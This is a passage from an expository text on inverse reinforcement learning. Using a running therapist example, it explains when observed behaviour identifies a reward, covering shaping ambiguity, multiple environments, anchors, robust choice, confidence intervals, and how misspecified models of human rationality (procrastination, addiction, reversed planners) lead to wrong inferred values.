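In the toxicity experiments, the researchers already knew they were looking for toxicity. They used prompts that tend to provoke toxic answers and had the untrained model for comparison. For a commercial model whose training is secret, Joselowitz and colleagues advise choosing prompts that bring out the property of interest. That could help an auditor confirm a suspected goal, but an auditor with no suspicion wouldn't know which prompts to choose.

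## Whether behaviour can determine the reward

Joselowitz and colleagues knew their language model's true reward but recovered it only roughly. More of the model's outputs or a better algorithm might have brought them closer. Sometimes neither can help, because two different rewards produce exactly the same behaviour. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out. To test for this, theorists assume that the analyst knows the demonstrator's policy, the dynamics, the discount factor and the behavioural model exactly, and ask which rewards are consistent with all of them.

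### Differences that change nothing

Some ambiguity concerns only the reward's scale and zero point. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns these into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an optimal demonstrator would make the same choices with either set in any environment. Amin and Singh prove that two state-only rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 makes them identical.

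This kind of ambiguity doesn't affect c, the therapist's trade-off between function and discomfort, because doubling both weights doesn't change their ratio. It does rule out some comparisons between people, since larger weights may only reflect more consistent choices. Adding a constant to the reward also causes problems if the demonstrator controls how long the task lasts, because an extra point per session makes longer treatment look better.

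Amin and Singh separate these differences from what they call experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards agree in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. For an optimal demonstrator and a state-only reward, Ng and Russell had already described the full set of candidates. A reward vector R fits the policy π if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

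P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, P_π is the matrix for the policy, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state under the policy. The condition means that taking action a once and then returning to the policy never leads, on average, to a better next state. Inequalities like these can only limit the possible rewards. For the therapist who always picks Moderate, c can similarly be anywhere between 0.5 and 2. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the inequalities because it makes every policy optimal, so no record of optimal behaviour can exclude it.

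### One policy, many rewards

A soft-optimal demonstrator reveals more, because the probabilities show how much better one action is than another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains unknown. Take any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the policy π is soft-optimal for the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) | s, a ]

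where λ is the weight on the entropy bonus. Half of the argument is a rearrangement. With λ = 1, a soft-optimal policy satisfies log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and Q(s, a) is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Solving for the reward gives the formula, with v equal to the true value function V. The other half is the surprising one. Cao and colleagues prove that every v works, so the policy alone contains no information about which v is right.

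Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The n missing numbers are the values of v, one for each state.

The terms in v are potential shaping, with Φ equal to −v. Cao and colleagues show that, for a soft-optimal demonstrator in a fixed environment, shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in a reward that depends on the state and action. When v = 0, the reward is the logarithm of the policy, so it only describes what the demonstrator did.

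### Helping or coping

Suppose a patient is either struggling or coping. While the patient struggles, the therapist helps in 80 per cent of sessions and holds back in the rest. Helping always leads to coping, and holding back leaves the patient struggling. Once the patient is coping, the patient stays that way, and the therapist has no more decisions to make. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

With v = 0 in both states, the reward is log 0.8 = −0.22 for helping and log 0.2 = −1.61 for holding back. If v is instead 5 for coping and still 0 for struggling, the reward for helping falls to −0.22 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.72, while the reward for holding back stays at −1.61.

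| | Helping reward (v = 0) | Coping reward (v = 5 for coping) |
|---|---|---|
| Help a struggling patient | −0.22 | −4.72 |
| Hold back | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Each session while the patient copes | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the helping reward, the therapist prefers helping for its own sake and gains nothing from the result. Under the coping reward, the therapist dislikes helping but does it because a coping patient is worth 0.5 per session from then on, or 5 in total. The long-run value of helping is then −4.72 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.22, the same as under the helping reward. Both rewards therefore predict help in 80 per cent of sessions, and observing more sessions would provide no evidence for one over the other.

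They make different predictions once something changes:

| Conditions | Share of sessions with help, helping reward | Share of sessions with help, coping reward |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 80% | 80% |
| Helping works 99% of the time | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| Helping works half the time | 80% | 71% |
| Helping never works | 80% | 4% |
| As observed, but with γ = 0.5 | 80% | 22% |

When helping never works, the therapist's choice does not affect the future, so only the immediate rewards matter. Under the coping reward, helping scores 3.11 lower than holding back, so the therapist helps with a probability of about 4 per cent. A clinic cannot tell from the original record whether its therapists would persist with a useless treatment.

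### Watching the demonstrator in another setting

The table also suggests a remedy, which is to observe the same therapist with other patients for whom helping makes no difference. With v(struggling) fixed at 0, the log-odds of helping these patients are 1.39 − 0.9 × v(coping), so the analyst can solve for v(coping). It is 0 if the therapist helps them 80 per cent of the time, 1.54 if the therapist helps 50 per cent of the time, and 5 if the therapist helps 4 per cent of the time.

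Cao and colleagues prove more generally that the behaviour of two soft-optimal demonstrators with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant, provided their dynamics or discount factors are sufficiently different. They write the reward formula once for each demonstrator and set the two expressions equal, which gives one linear equation for each state-action pair. The unknowns are the values of every state for both demonstrators.

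*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition for "sufficiently different" that a computer can check. With |S| states there are 2|S| unknowns, and the matrix of the equations must have rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that exactly 2|S| − 1 of the equations are independent. The remaining unknown is the harmless constant. In the therapist example, three combinations of state and action give three independent equations for four unknowns, so the condition holds.

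It also holds when helping works for 99 per cent of the other patients, but in that case the two rewards predict 80.0 and 79.9 per cent. Telling these predictions apart would take several hundred thousand recorded decisions. Cao and colleagues warn of this problem. In practice the equations must be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies don't cause large errors in the solution. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's angle between environments measures the same weakness.

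The result can also mislead if the two records come from different therapists. The example has so few equations that any pair of records yields a shared reward, even if the therapists have different aims. In a larger problem with many actions, the equations outnumber the unknowns, and a contradiction between them would show that no shared reward exists.

The therapist also has to know that helping makes no difference to the other patients. Someone who keeps helping 80 per cent of the time may like helping, or may not have noticed that it makes no difference. Economists usually assume that people's beliefs about the dynamics are correct, an assumption known as rational expectations. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers instead took the reward as known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and inferred servers' beliefs about their chances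 of winning when they serve in each direction. An analyst who knows neither the reward nor the beliefs has far too many unknowns to determine from a policy.

#### Different discount factors

The second setting can have the same dynamics if the demonstrators differ in patience. In the table, a therapist with γ = 0.5 helps 80 per cent of the time under the helping reward and 22 per cent under the coping reward. A locum who is about to leave might be such a person. Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors are enough exactly when the actions have sufficiently varied effects on the next state. More precisely, a constant v must be the only kind that gives the same average next value under every action. The condition fails completely for the therapist choosing among three exercises, because today's exercise never affects tomorrow's state. (That example doesn't need it, since the future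 cancels out of every comparison.)

The analyst must know both discount factors but can seldom infer them from behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite Abbring and Daljord (2020), who identify the discount factor, but only with restrictions on the reward.

A course of treatment with a fixed end has a similar effect, because the therapist has less and less future to consider. If nothing after the last session matters, the therapist helps in that session 80 per cent of the time under the helping reward and 4 per cent under the coping reward. The analyst can then use the session before it to infer how much the therapist values coping. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues, give general conditions for this to work. It must be possible to reach every state at the same point in the course, and the actions must vary enough in how much time they lead people to spend in each state.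 The analyst must also know the reward attached to the final state. This last condition is hard to meet in a clinic, because a good therapist cares how the patient gets on after discharge.

#### More demonstrators, and experiments

The rank condition extends to three or more demonstrators, and each new one can add equations. But Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators is enough to determine the reward if the state includes an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what anyone does. Examples are the weather, the stock market or, in a clinic, perhaps how busy the ward is. If the reward for every action on busy days were one point lower, no therapist would act differently, because no therapist can make the ward less busy. This ambiguity doesn't affect forecasts of what therapists will do as long as they have no control over busyness. It matters if the clinic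 starts letting them choose their shifts, or if a manager wants to know how much they dislike busy days.

This negative result led Rolland and colleagues to a more modest goal. They give conditions under which records from several environments are enough to train an optimal agent for a new one, even though the reward remains partly unknown.

Amin and Singh let the analyst design the environments in which the demonstrator acts. If the analyst can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions, a small, logarithmic number of experiments removes all the experimental ambiguity about an optimal demonstrator's state-only reward. If the analyst has to choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best possible strategy.

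The exercise example shows why so few experiments can be enough. If the therapist who always picks Moderate switches to a new exercise with 4.25 units of function and 2 of discomfort, then c is below 1.25, the middle of its range. Each well-chosen offer halves the range, so eight offers narrow it to less than 0.01. A clinic can vary the exercises it offers, but it can't ethically arrange for help to stop working.

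### Assumptions in place of a second setting

With only one record, the analyst has to get the missing information from assumptions about the reward. One option is to assume that it depends only on the state, as Fu, Luo and Levine did. Helping and holding back must then earn the same in the example, which requires

log(0.8 / 0.2) = 0.9 × ( v(coping) − v(struggling) )

The two values therefore differ by 1.54, and a session with a coping patient is worth 1.76 more than one with a struggling patient. If helping stopped working, the therapist would have no reason to prefer either action and would help half the time. From the same record, the helping reward predicted that the therapist would help 80 per cent of the time, and the coping reward predicted 4 per cent.

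This assumption can be tested when there are many actions, because each extra action adds an equation without adding an unknown. If no v satisfies all the equations, no state-only reward can explain the behaviour. Cao and colleagues also corrected Fu and colleagues' theorem, which had left the role of the actions unclear. With only one action, for instance, the record contains no information about the reward, even if every state is linked to every other. Their version also covers random dynamics, provided there are enough distinct actions.

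The theorem fails when the process strictly alternates, for example when every assessment session leads to a treatment session and every treatment session to an assessment. Adding 1 to the reward for each assessment and subtracting 1/0.9 = 1.11 from the reward for each treatment then leaves behaviour unchanged, because the discounted amounts cancel. So nobody could tell from any record whether the therapist prefers assessing or treating.

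Economists more often choose one action in each state as an anchor and fix its reward. Lee, Sudhir and Wang, for example, set the reward for giving up a serial to zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) generalises this by showing that it is enough to know the average reward in each state under some reference policy. That average could come from a separate dataset where researchers observed rewards.

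Anchors do a great deal of work, as the helping example shows. Set the reward for holding back to 0:

| Assumed reward per session while the patient copes | Inferred reward for helping | Predicted share with help if it never works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +15.9 | almost 100% |
| 2 | −2.1 | 11% |

Both versions fit the observed 80 per cent perfectly, so whether the therapist appears to enjoy helping or to find it a burden depends entirely on a number the analyst assumed. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason. If the anchor is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong, and possibly the forecasts too, even though the fit is still perfect.

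Using only a few features also narrows the set of rewards that fit the behaviour. Rolland and colleagues show that with d features there are only d weights to find, and that if no combination of the features is constant, the reward is no longer uncertain by an added constant. The example of the therapist who varies the exercise gave two equations, just enough to determine two weights. They would not be enough if the analyst added squared discomfort as a third feature.

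The two schools therefore conflict over adding features. Extra features help ensure that an apprentice matches the therapist's performance, which is all it has to do. For someone who wants to recover the weights, each added feature makes them less certain, but leaving out a feature that matters makes them wrong.

### How much ambiguity each use can tolerate

An analyst can sometimes answer a question without identifying a single reward. Skalse groups rewards that give the same answer to a given question, and treats the data as sufficient for that question if every reward consistent with them falls into the same group.

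Two ways of grouping rewards are especially useful. The stricter one treats rewards as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, while the looser one only requires them to agree on which policies are optimal. Skalse proves that two rewards rank policies identically exactly when one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution among outcomes. Redistribution applies when the reward depends on the next state. For example, if helping works half the time, a reward of 0 for helping has the same average as a reward of 10 when it works and −10 when it doesn't, so behaviour can't distinguish them.

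A soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, neither of which changes the order of policies. A record of soft-optimal behaviour is therefore enough to rank every policy in the same environment, while a record of optimal behaviour is enough only in the trivial case of one state and two actions. For example, therapists with c = 0.6 and c = 1.9 both always pick Moderate, but they rank Intense and Gentle in opposite orders.

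Van der Laan and colleagues add that an analyst can compute the exact differences in value between policies, as well as their order, by using the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy as if it were the reward. In the example, always helping is worth 15.9 more than never helping under both the helping reward and the coping reward. An analyst can use the same substitution to predict what a soft-optimal demonstrator would do if some actions were removed, as long as the dynamics of the remaining actions stay the same.

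| Use | Soft-optimal record | Optimal record |
|---|---|---|
| Find an optimal policy in the same environment | Enough | Enough, if it shows every action tied for best |
| Rank all policies in the same environment | Enough | Not enough |
| Predict choices after an action disappears | Enough | Not enough in general |
| Predict choices under new dynamics or a new discount factor | Not enough in general | Not enough in general |

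The bottom row is a problem for those who want to recover the true reward. The remaining ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the demonstrator was observed but matters under new dynamics, where a recovered reward was supposed to be most useful. If helping stops working, always helping is 13.9 better than never helping under the helping reward and 31.1 worse under the coping reward.

Skalse gives a stronger negative result, using a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1. A larger distance means a greater possible loss from optimising the wrong reward. If the dynamics change at all, two rewards that fit the same behaviour under any of the three standard behavioural models can be the maximum distance of 1 apart. The same is true if the discount factor changes at all, provided that actions have some effect on the next state.

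This problem is usually less serious than it sounds, because the worst cases depend on allowing rewards of unlimited size. In the example, the therapist has never helped a patient and seen no improvement, so the record is consistent with a reward of minus a million for that outcome. If helping then failed once in a thousand sessions, that reward would lower the average reward by 1,000 per session. An analyst who can rule out such extreme rewards can make much better forecasts. With v(coping) between 0 and 5 and helping that works 99 per cent of the time, the predicted share of sessions with help is between 79.9 and 80.0 per cent. Small changes therefore do little harm to forecasts if the rewards are moderate, but the analyst needs information from outside the record to limit their size.

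### Choosing well when several rewards remain

Skalse's test gives a yes or a no. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the answer is often hard to work out, and that a "no" doesn't tell the analyst whether the possible loss is trivial or disastrous. They also criticise the usual practice of picking an arbitrary reward from the candidates and acting as if it were true. Instead, they define a loss L(r, x), the cost of decision x if r is the true reward, and choose the x that minimises

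max over all candidate rewards r of L(r, x)

This is the decision with the smallest worst-case loss. They call that loss the uninformativeness of the data for the intended use.

After the clinic sells the machine used for Moderate, a program must choose between Gentle, worth 1 per session to the therapist, and Intense, worth 4 − 3c. If the program always chooses Gentle, the worst case is c = 0.5, where Intense would have been better by 1.5. If it always chooses Intense, the worst case is c = 2, where Gentle would have been better by 3. Choosing Intense a third of the time gives a loss of 1 at both extremes, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss. The uninformativeness is therefore 1 per session, and a manager can decide whether to accept that or spend money on learning more about c.

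The same calculation applies to estimates. Hard's advantage over Moderate, 2 − c, lies between 0 and 1.5. An analyst who happens to pick c = 0.5 will report 1.5 and may be wrong by as much as 1.5. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.75, which is wrong by at most 0.75.

When the clinic wants the reward itself, a robust choice may describe no therapist's aims well. Suppose a survey had shown that every therapist has either c = 0.5 or c = 2. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error would be 1.25, which is a sensible hedge but not a value that any therapist has. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the robust reward need not be one of the candidates, although researchers have always looked for a reward among them.

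The method can also be very cautious because it uses no probabilities, so a far-fetched reward has as much influence as a plausible one. In the helping example, where nothing limits v(coping), the worst-case loss under new dynamics would be infinite. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by requiring every reward to lie between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, only estimates how strongly a person prefers one policy to another, and they prove how much data and computation it needs.

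Lazzati and Metelli's measure of uninformativeness quantifies the disagreement between the two schools. An apprentice that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations exactly has zero loss for every reward in the class, so the record's uninformativeness for imitation is zero. They note that many imitation algorithms already amount to a robust choice of this kind. The uninformativeness can be large when the same record is used for other purposes.

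### Confidence intervals for what the data do determine

Real records are finite, which adds a second kind of uncertainty, sampling error. Economists have long reported confidence intervals for rewards, but their methods require a formula for the reward with a few unknown parameters, and the intervals can be misleading if the formula is wrong. Flexible IRL methods don't need such a formula, but they generally don't provide valid intervals.

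Van der Laan and colleagues estimate only quantities that the policy and the dynamics determine, such as the difference in value between two policies, or a reward with a suitable anchor. An analyst can estimate the policy and the dynamics with any machine-learning method. Plugging these estimates into the formula gives a biased answer, because flexible methods smooth the data. The procedure adds a correction based on the differences between what the demonstrators did and what the fitted models predicted, so that small errors in the models largely cancel. The corrected estimate's error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded histories, and its distribution approaches a bell curve. In large samples, no other well-behaved method has a smaller variance.

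In the helping example, suppose the record contains 100 independent decisions about struggling patients, and the therapist helped in 80 of them. The advantage of always helping over never helping is log p − 10 log(1 − p), where p is the probability of helping. At p = 0.8 the advantage is 15.9, with a standard error of about 2.05 and a 95 per cent interval from 11.9 to 19.9. The interval is valid whether the therapist has the helping reward or the coping reward.

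The theory requires that every action has a reasonable chance of appearing in every state, that the fitted models improve quickly enough as data accumulate, that the demonstrator is soft-optimal and that the analyst knows γ. The first requirement would exclude the therapist who always picks Moderate and, in intensive care, any treatment that doctors never give to some kinds of patient.

An interval also covers only the error from a limited sample. Suppose the clinic asks how often the therapist would help if helping never worked. From the same 100 decisions, an analyst who assumes the helping reward gets a 95 per cent interval of 71 to 87 per cent, while one who assumes v(coping) = 5 gets 3 to 7 per cent. With a million decisions, both intervals would be very narrow but just as far apart.

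## Whether a reward that predicts choices shows what a person values

Even if an analyst has unlimited records from enough environments to single out one reward, that reward depends on the assumed model of how the person chooses. If the model is wrong, more data can make the analyst more certain of the wrong reward.

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe how a reward that predicts choices can fail to show what a person values. They think IRL is a promising way for AI systems to learn human values, but they point out that nobody observes those values directly. In one of their examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and an analyst who assumes that people know everything relevant infers that the person wanted a walk. In another, someone keeps forgetting a password, and the analyst infers that the person intends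 to keep resetting it. Better modelling of memory and knowledge could fix both mistakes, but the post's three longer cases are harder to fix.

### Alice and the deadline

Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, at a cost of 1, or relaxes at no cost. If she does the work, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. The analyst knows the costs and wants to infer R.

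A rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day. Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on this imagined record, assuming that she acts optimally apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After six days of waiting, the analysis gave a very high probability to R being below 1, which would mean that Alice doesn't care enough about the paper to write it.

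Yet people often put off tasks that matter a great deal to them. One explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply over the first part of a delay and more slowly after that. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the standard example. People typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day arrives, they sometimes take the $100 instead of waiting another day for the $110. A person with a constant discount factor γ would not switch.

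Suppose Alice divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d, that R is 8, and that the reward arrives three days after the deadline whenever she does the work. On day 8, the reward is worth 8/5 = 1.6 to her. Working today is worth 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. Working tomorrow is worth 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, because tomorrow's effort counts only half as much, so she waits. She waits on every earlier day for the same reason, so she does nothing for eight days even though she values the paper at eight times the effort of writing it. On day 9 she can't put it off any longer, and she works because the reward is now worth 8/4 = 2, which is more than the effort of 1.

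Steinhardt and Evans also tried a model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting without assuming it. Under this model, the inferred probability that Alice didn't care never became high.

The case shows that a wrong behavioural model can produce a confident mistake about someone's values. But the mistaken model also predicts badly, since under it Alice has little reason to work on day 9. Once she works that day, the estimate of R returns to roughly where it started, because the whole record is now put down to noise. An analyst who compared the two models' predictions would have a reason to prefer the second model. The case is not evidence that real procrastinators discount hyperbolically. Someone else with the same record might have been waiting for a colleague's data.

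### Ninety-nine boring days

A person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An analyst who infers that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 per cent of the actions correctly. The right explanation, that the person values the goal, can predict all of them, but only if the analyst also understands how the work leads to the goal. If small errors in that understanding cause wrong predictions on two days, the right explanation predicts 98 per cent of the actions, fewer than the wrong one.

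If a person does boring work only to reach a goal, a reward that values the work itself can predict their choices until a shortcut appears. The person will then take the shortcut, while the reward predicts more work. Records from more varied situations would expose this error, just as offering new exercises reveals more about a therapist's trade-offs. Choosing a reward by its accuracy on the existing record is risky, because the most informative day may be one in a hundred and so have little effect on that accuracy.

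Scoring each day's forecast with the −log p penalty used for the therapist's exercises would reduce the problem. An analyst who expects boring work with 99 per cent probability every day incurs a total penalty of 5.6, most of it on day 100. The right explanation can be considerably less certain and still incur a lower total, as long as it gives each day's action a probability above about 94.6 per cent.

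Steinhardt and Evans consider a similar objection, that someone who understands a person's goal should be able to make finer predictions about how the person works. They reply that linguistic theory suggested language models with grammatical trees would predict text best, but models that treated text as a simple sequence scored higher. This is only an analogy, but it shows that a model closer to the real mechanism doesn't always predict better. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, though an analyst would need some idea of the goal to know which those are.

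The record of a person's choices often leaves out later outcomes. An internet service may log that a student read course notes most evenings, but not the exam or the internship that followed.

### Bob the smoker

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would continue even if a universally effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about the health effects, or he may think he would start again whatever happened. A reward that gives smoking a high value predicts his behaviour accurately in a wide range of conditions. But they think an AI system assisting Bob should avoid promoting the habit, for example by not offering him cigarettes at random moments. In their view, this doesn't impose other people's values on him, because his persistence doesn't show that he values smoking. They conclude that predicting actions is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for learning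 values, and that standard IRL would miss Bob's values even with data from infinitely many random scenarios.

The case of Bob is a good argument against treating accurate prediction as proof of what a person values. But it relies on the assumption that Bob doesn't value smoking, which rests on common judgements about addiction. Some smokers know the risks and would say, after careful thought, that the pleasure is worth it.

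Both explanations for Bob's behaviour also concern his beliefs. If he is in denial, he might stop once someone convinced him of the harm, and an analyst who modelled his beliefs could use that. The hardest case is if Bob knows all the facts, sincerely wishes he didn't smoke, and smokes in every scenario anyway. A complete record of his behaviour would include what he says about this wish. An analyst who could perfectly predict both his words and his smoking would still have to decide which is better evidence of his values.

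A therapist may avoid Intense because it causes discomfort, or because they fear complaints and consider that fear a weakness. If the fear affects every choice just as concern about discomfort would, the inferred c will predict the therapist's choices well but won't show what they think is best for patients.

### Separating preferences from irrationality

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general result about this difficulty. It describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, mistakes and biases. The analyst knows the person's complete policy π and has to find a planner and a reward for which p(R) = π.

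Every reward belongs to such a pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. For the therapist who always picks Moderate from three exercises, the possibilities include:

| Planner | Reward for Gentle | Reward for Moderate | Reward for Intense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Picks Moderate whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
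| Picks the highest reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The top row describes a competent therapist with c = 1. The second describes a therapist who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst option. The third describes one who wants nothing and acts from habit, and the last describes one who values using Moderate for its own sake. All four fit the record perfectly, but they imply very different actions for a helper. A robot that maximised the rewards in the second row would avoid Moderate.

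A second environment can resolve much of the ambiguity that remains under a correct behavioural model, but it can't distinguish a therapist who maximises a reward from one who minimises its reverse. When Hard becomes available, the competent therapist switches to it because it is worth 3. Under the reversed reward it is worth −3, so the therapist who picks the option with the lowest reward switches too. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment.

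Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which reward is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate π, because applying p to R produces π. With π in hand, a few extra lines of code are enough to build the habit explanation or a reward for following π. These explanations are therefore almost as short as the shortest possible one. Reversing the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite.

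Armstrong and Mindermann then argue, as a conjecture rather than a theorem, that the pair most people would find reasonable is longer than these because it would have to specify the exact size of every bias. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

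A serious objection to the conjecture is that a reasonable pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate someone's behaviour. If the brain computes choices from goals and biases, the shortest program for those choices may have to do the same, and the artificial pairs would then be slightly longer. The argument for the conjecture might also apply to physics, where a single "law" that lists everything that happens could explain the history of the universe at little extra length. Few physicists would stop looking for simple laws for that reason. The objection has some force, but it relies on a small difference in length and doesn't solve the problem of reversed rewards.

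An analyst can exclude reversed rewards by assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Other, less crude explanations remain, such as that a therapist pursues a goal on weekdays and acts from habit at weekends. Armstrong and Mindermann welcome such assumptions but argue that they can't be learned from observation. They call them normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards are likely. They think people often agree about one another's aims because people already share many normative assumptions.

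Their paper also suggests looking at how a person reaches a decision. A poker player with a full house faces a confident opponent and calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits both rewards, although they are exact opposites in this hand. Reading her decision procedure could distinguish them, but only if we knew what each part of it represented, which is itself a hard problem in a human brain.

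### Which errors each behavioural model tolerates

Skalse and Abate start with the standard behavioural models and ask how wrong each can be. The analyst assumes a model f, but the demonstrator follows another model g. With unlimited data, the analyst arrives at a reward R_h that explains the observed policy:

f(R_h) = g(R\*)

where R\* is the true reward. Model f tolerates the error if every R_h that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R\*. As before, "equivalent" can mean having the same optimal policies or, more strictly, the same ranking of all policies.

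| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if every action is possible and the best actions are likeliest | Wrong noise level only |
| Causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Wrong entropy weight only |

The Boltzmann model resembles causal entropy (the soft-optimal model), except that the demonstrator values each action as if all later choices will be optimal.

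The Boltzmann model is the most forgiving, but it can still lead an analyst to infer the wrong reward. Suppose a therapist with c = 0.6 picks the best of three exercises 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random. The therapist uses Moderate in 93.3 per cent of sessions and each of the others in 3.3 per cent. An analyst who assumes the Boltzmann model infers weights of 3.33 and −3.33, so c = 1. These weights correctly rank Moderate first. But if the clinic sells the machine for Moderate, they predict an even split between Gentle and Intense, whereas the therapist prefers Intense by 1.2.

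Alice doesn't meet even the lenient condition. On each of the first eight days, she relaxes even though working is the best action. The Boltzmann model can account for occasional mistakes, but not for a bias that makes the worse action more common.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, except in trivial cases, such as a wrong discount factor in an environment where actions never affect the next state. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a discount factor or dynamics close to the true ones would still lead to similar rewards.

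### When small errors have large effects

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, and actions affect the next state, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 from the true one. Distance here runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two rewards rank all policies in opposite order. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so an inferred reward at that distance is practically unrelated to the true one.

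The paper explains the result with a three-state example in which an agent can go from the first state to the last directly or through the middle one. In a clinical version, a doctor can send a patient home directly, for a reward of 1, or to a rehabilitation ward first. The doctor's discount factor is 0.91, but the analyst assumes 0.90.

| Reward function | Transfer to ward | Going home from ward | Value of ward at γ = 0.90 | Value of ward at γ = 0.91 |
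|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Moderate candidate | 0.02 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.84 |
| Extreme candidate | 90.02 | −98 | 1.82 | 0.84 |

Both candidate rewards explain the doctor's choices perfectly at the assumed discount factor of 0.90, because they give the ward its true value to the doctor. If a programmer later corrects the discount factor to 0.91, the extreme candidate makes going straight home the better choice.

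It does so only by using rewards far larger than the true ones. If the analyst knew that no reward exceeded 10 in size, the same correction would change the ward's value by at most about 0.1, and the ward would remain the better choice. The discount factor is hard to get right because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

Wrong dynamics cause the same problem. Suppose an agent on a slippery grid tries to move right and has an equal chance of going straight right, up-right or down-right. A reward of 1 for each of these moves averages 1, as does a reward of −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both rewards fit the agent's behaviour on the slippery grid, but on a grid where it doesn't slip, the first favours moving right and the second penalises it.

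A third result is that if behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, as in the Boltzmann and causal entropy models, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can turn the inferred reward into nearly the opposite of the true one. Every finite record contains some error. For example, a therapist who chooses Moderate over Gentle 50.1 per cent of the time slightly prefers Moderate, but a record that shows 49.9 per cent implies the opposite preference. Excluding very small rewards doesn't prevent this, because potential shaping can make a reward arbitrarily large while the part that affects behaviour stays tiny.

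This third result is less worrying when the demonstrator has strong preferences. If a therapist picks one exercise 93 per cent of the time and another 3 per cent, a small sampling error won't reverse their order. A therapist who is almost indifferent between two exercises loses little if a program chooses the wrong one.

All three results concern the worst case, so a single pair of rewards can rule out a guarantee. Limiting the candidates to plausible rewards can also help here, if the true reward is among them. Skalse also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward but more accurate models reduced them. The theorems therefore justify checking an inferred reward carefully, but they don't show that every approximate model is useless.

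### What matching avoids and what it copies

The guarantee for matching feature expectations does not depend on a model of how the demonstrator behaves. It therefore holds whether the demonstrator is rational, biased or acting from habit, as long as the task and environment stay the same and the features include everything that matters.

Matching also copes better with a slightly wrong discount factor. Suppose the apprentice matches exactly at γ = 0.90, but the true value is 0.91. Under Abbeel and Ng's limits on features and weights, the two policies' average rewards differ by at most 1 at any step. The difference in value is therefore at most

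Σₜ (0.91ᵗ − 0.90ᵗ) = 11.1 − 10 = 1.1

or about a tenth of the largest possible value. If the true discount factor were 0.901, the difference would be at most 0.1, so the loss disappears as the error shrinks. This depends partly on the limit on the weights, and similar limits would also make an inferred reward more reliable.

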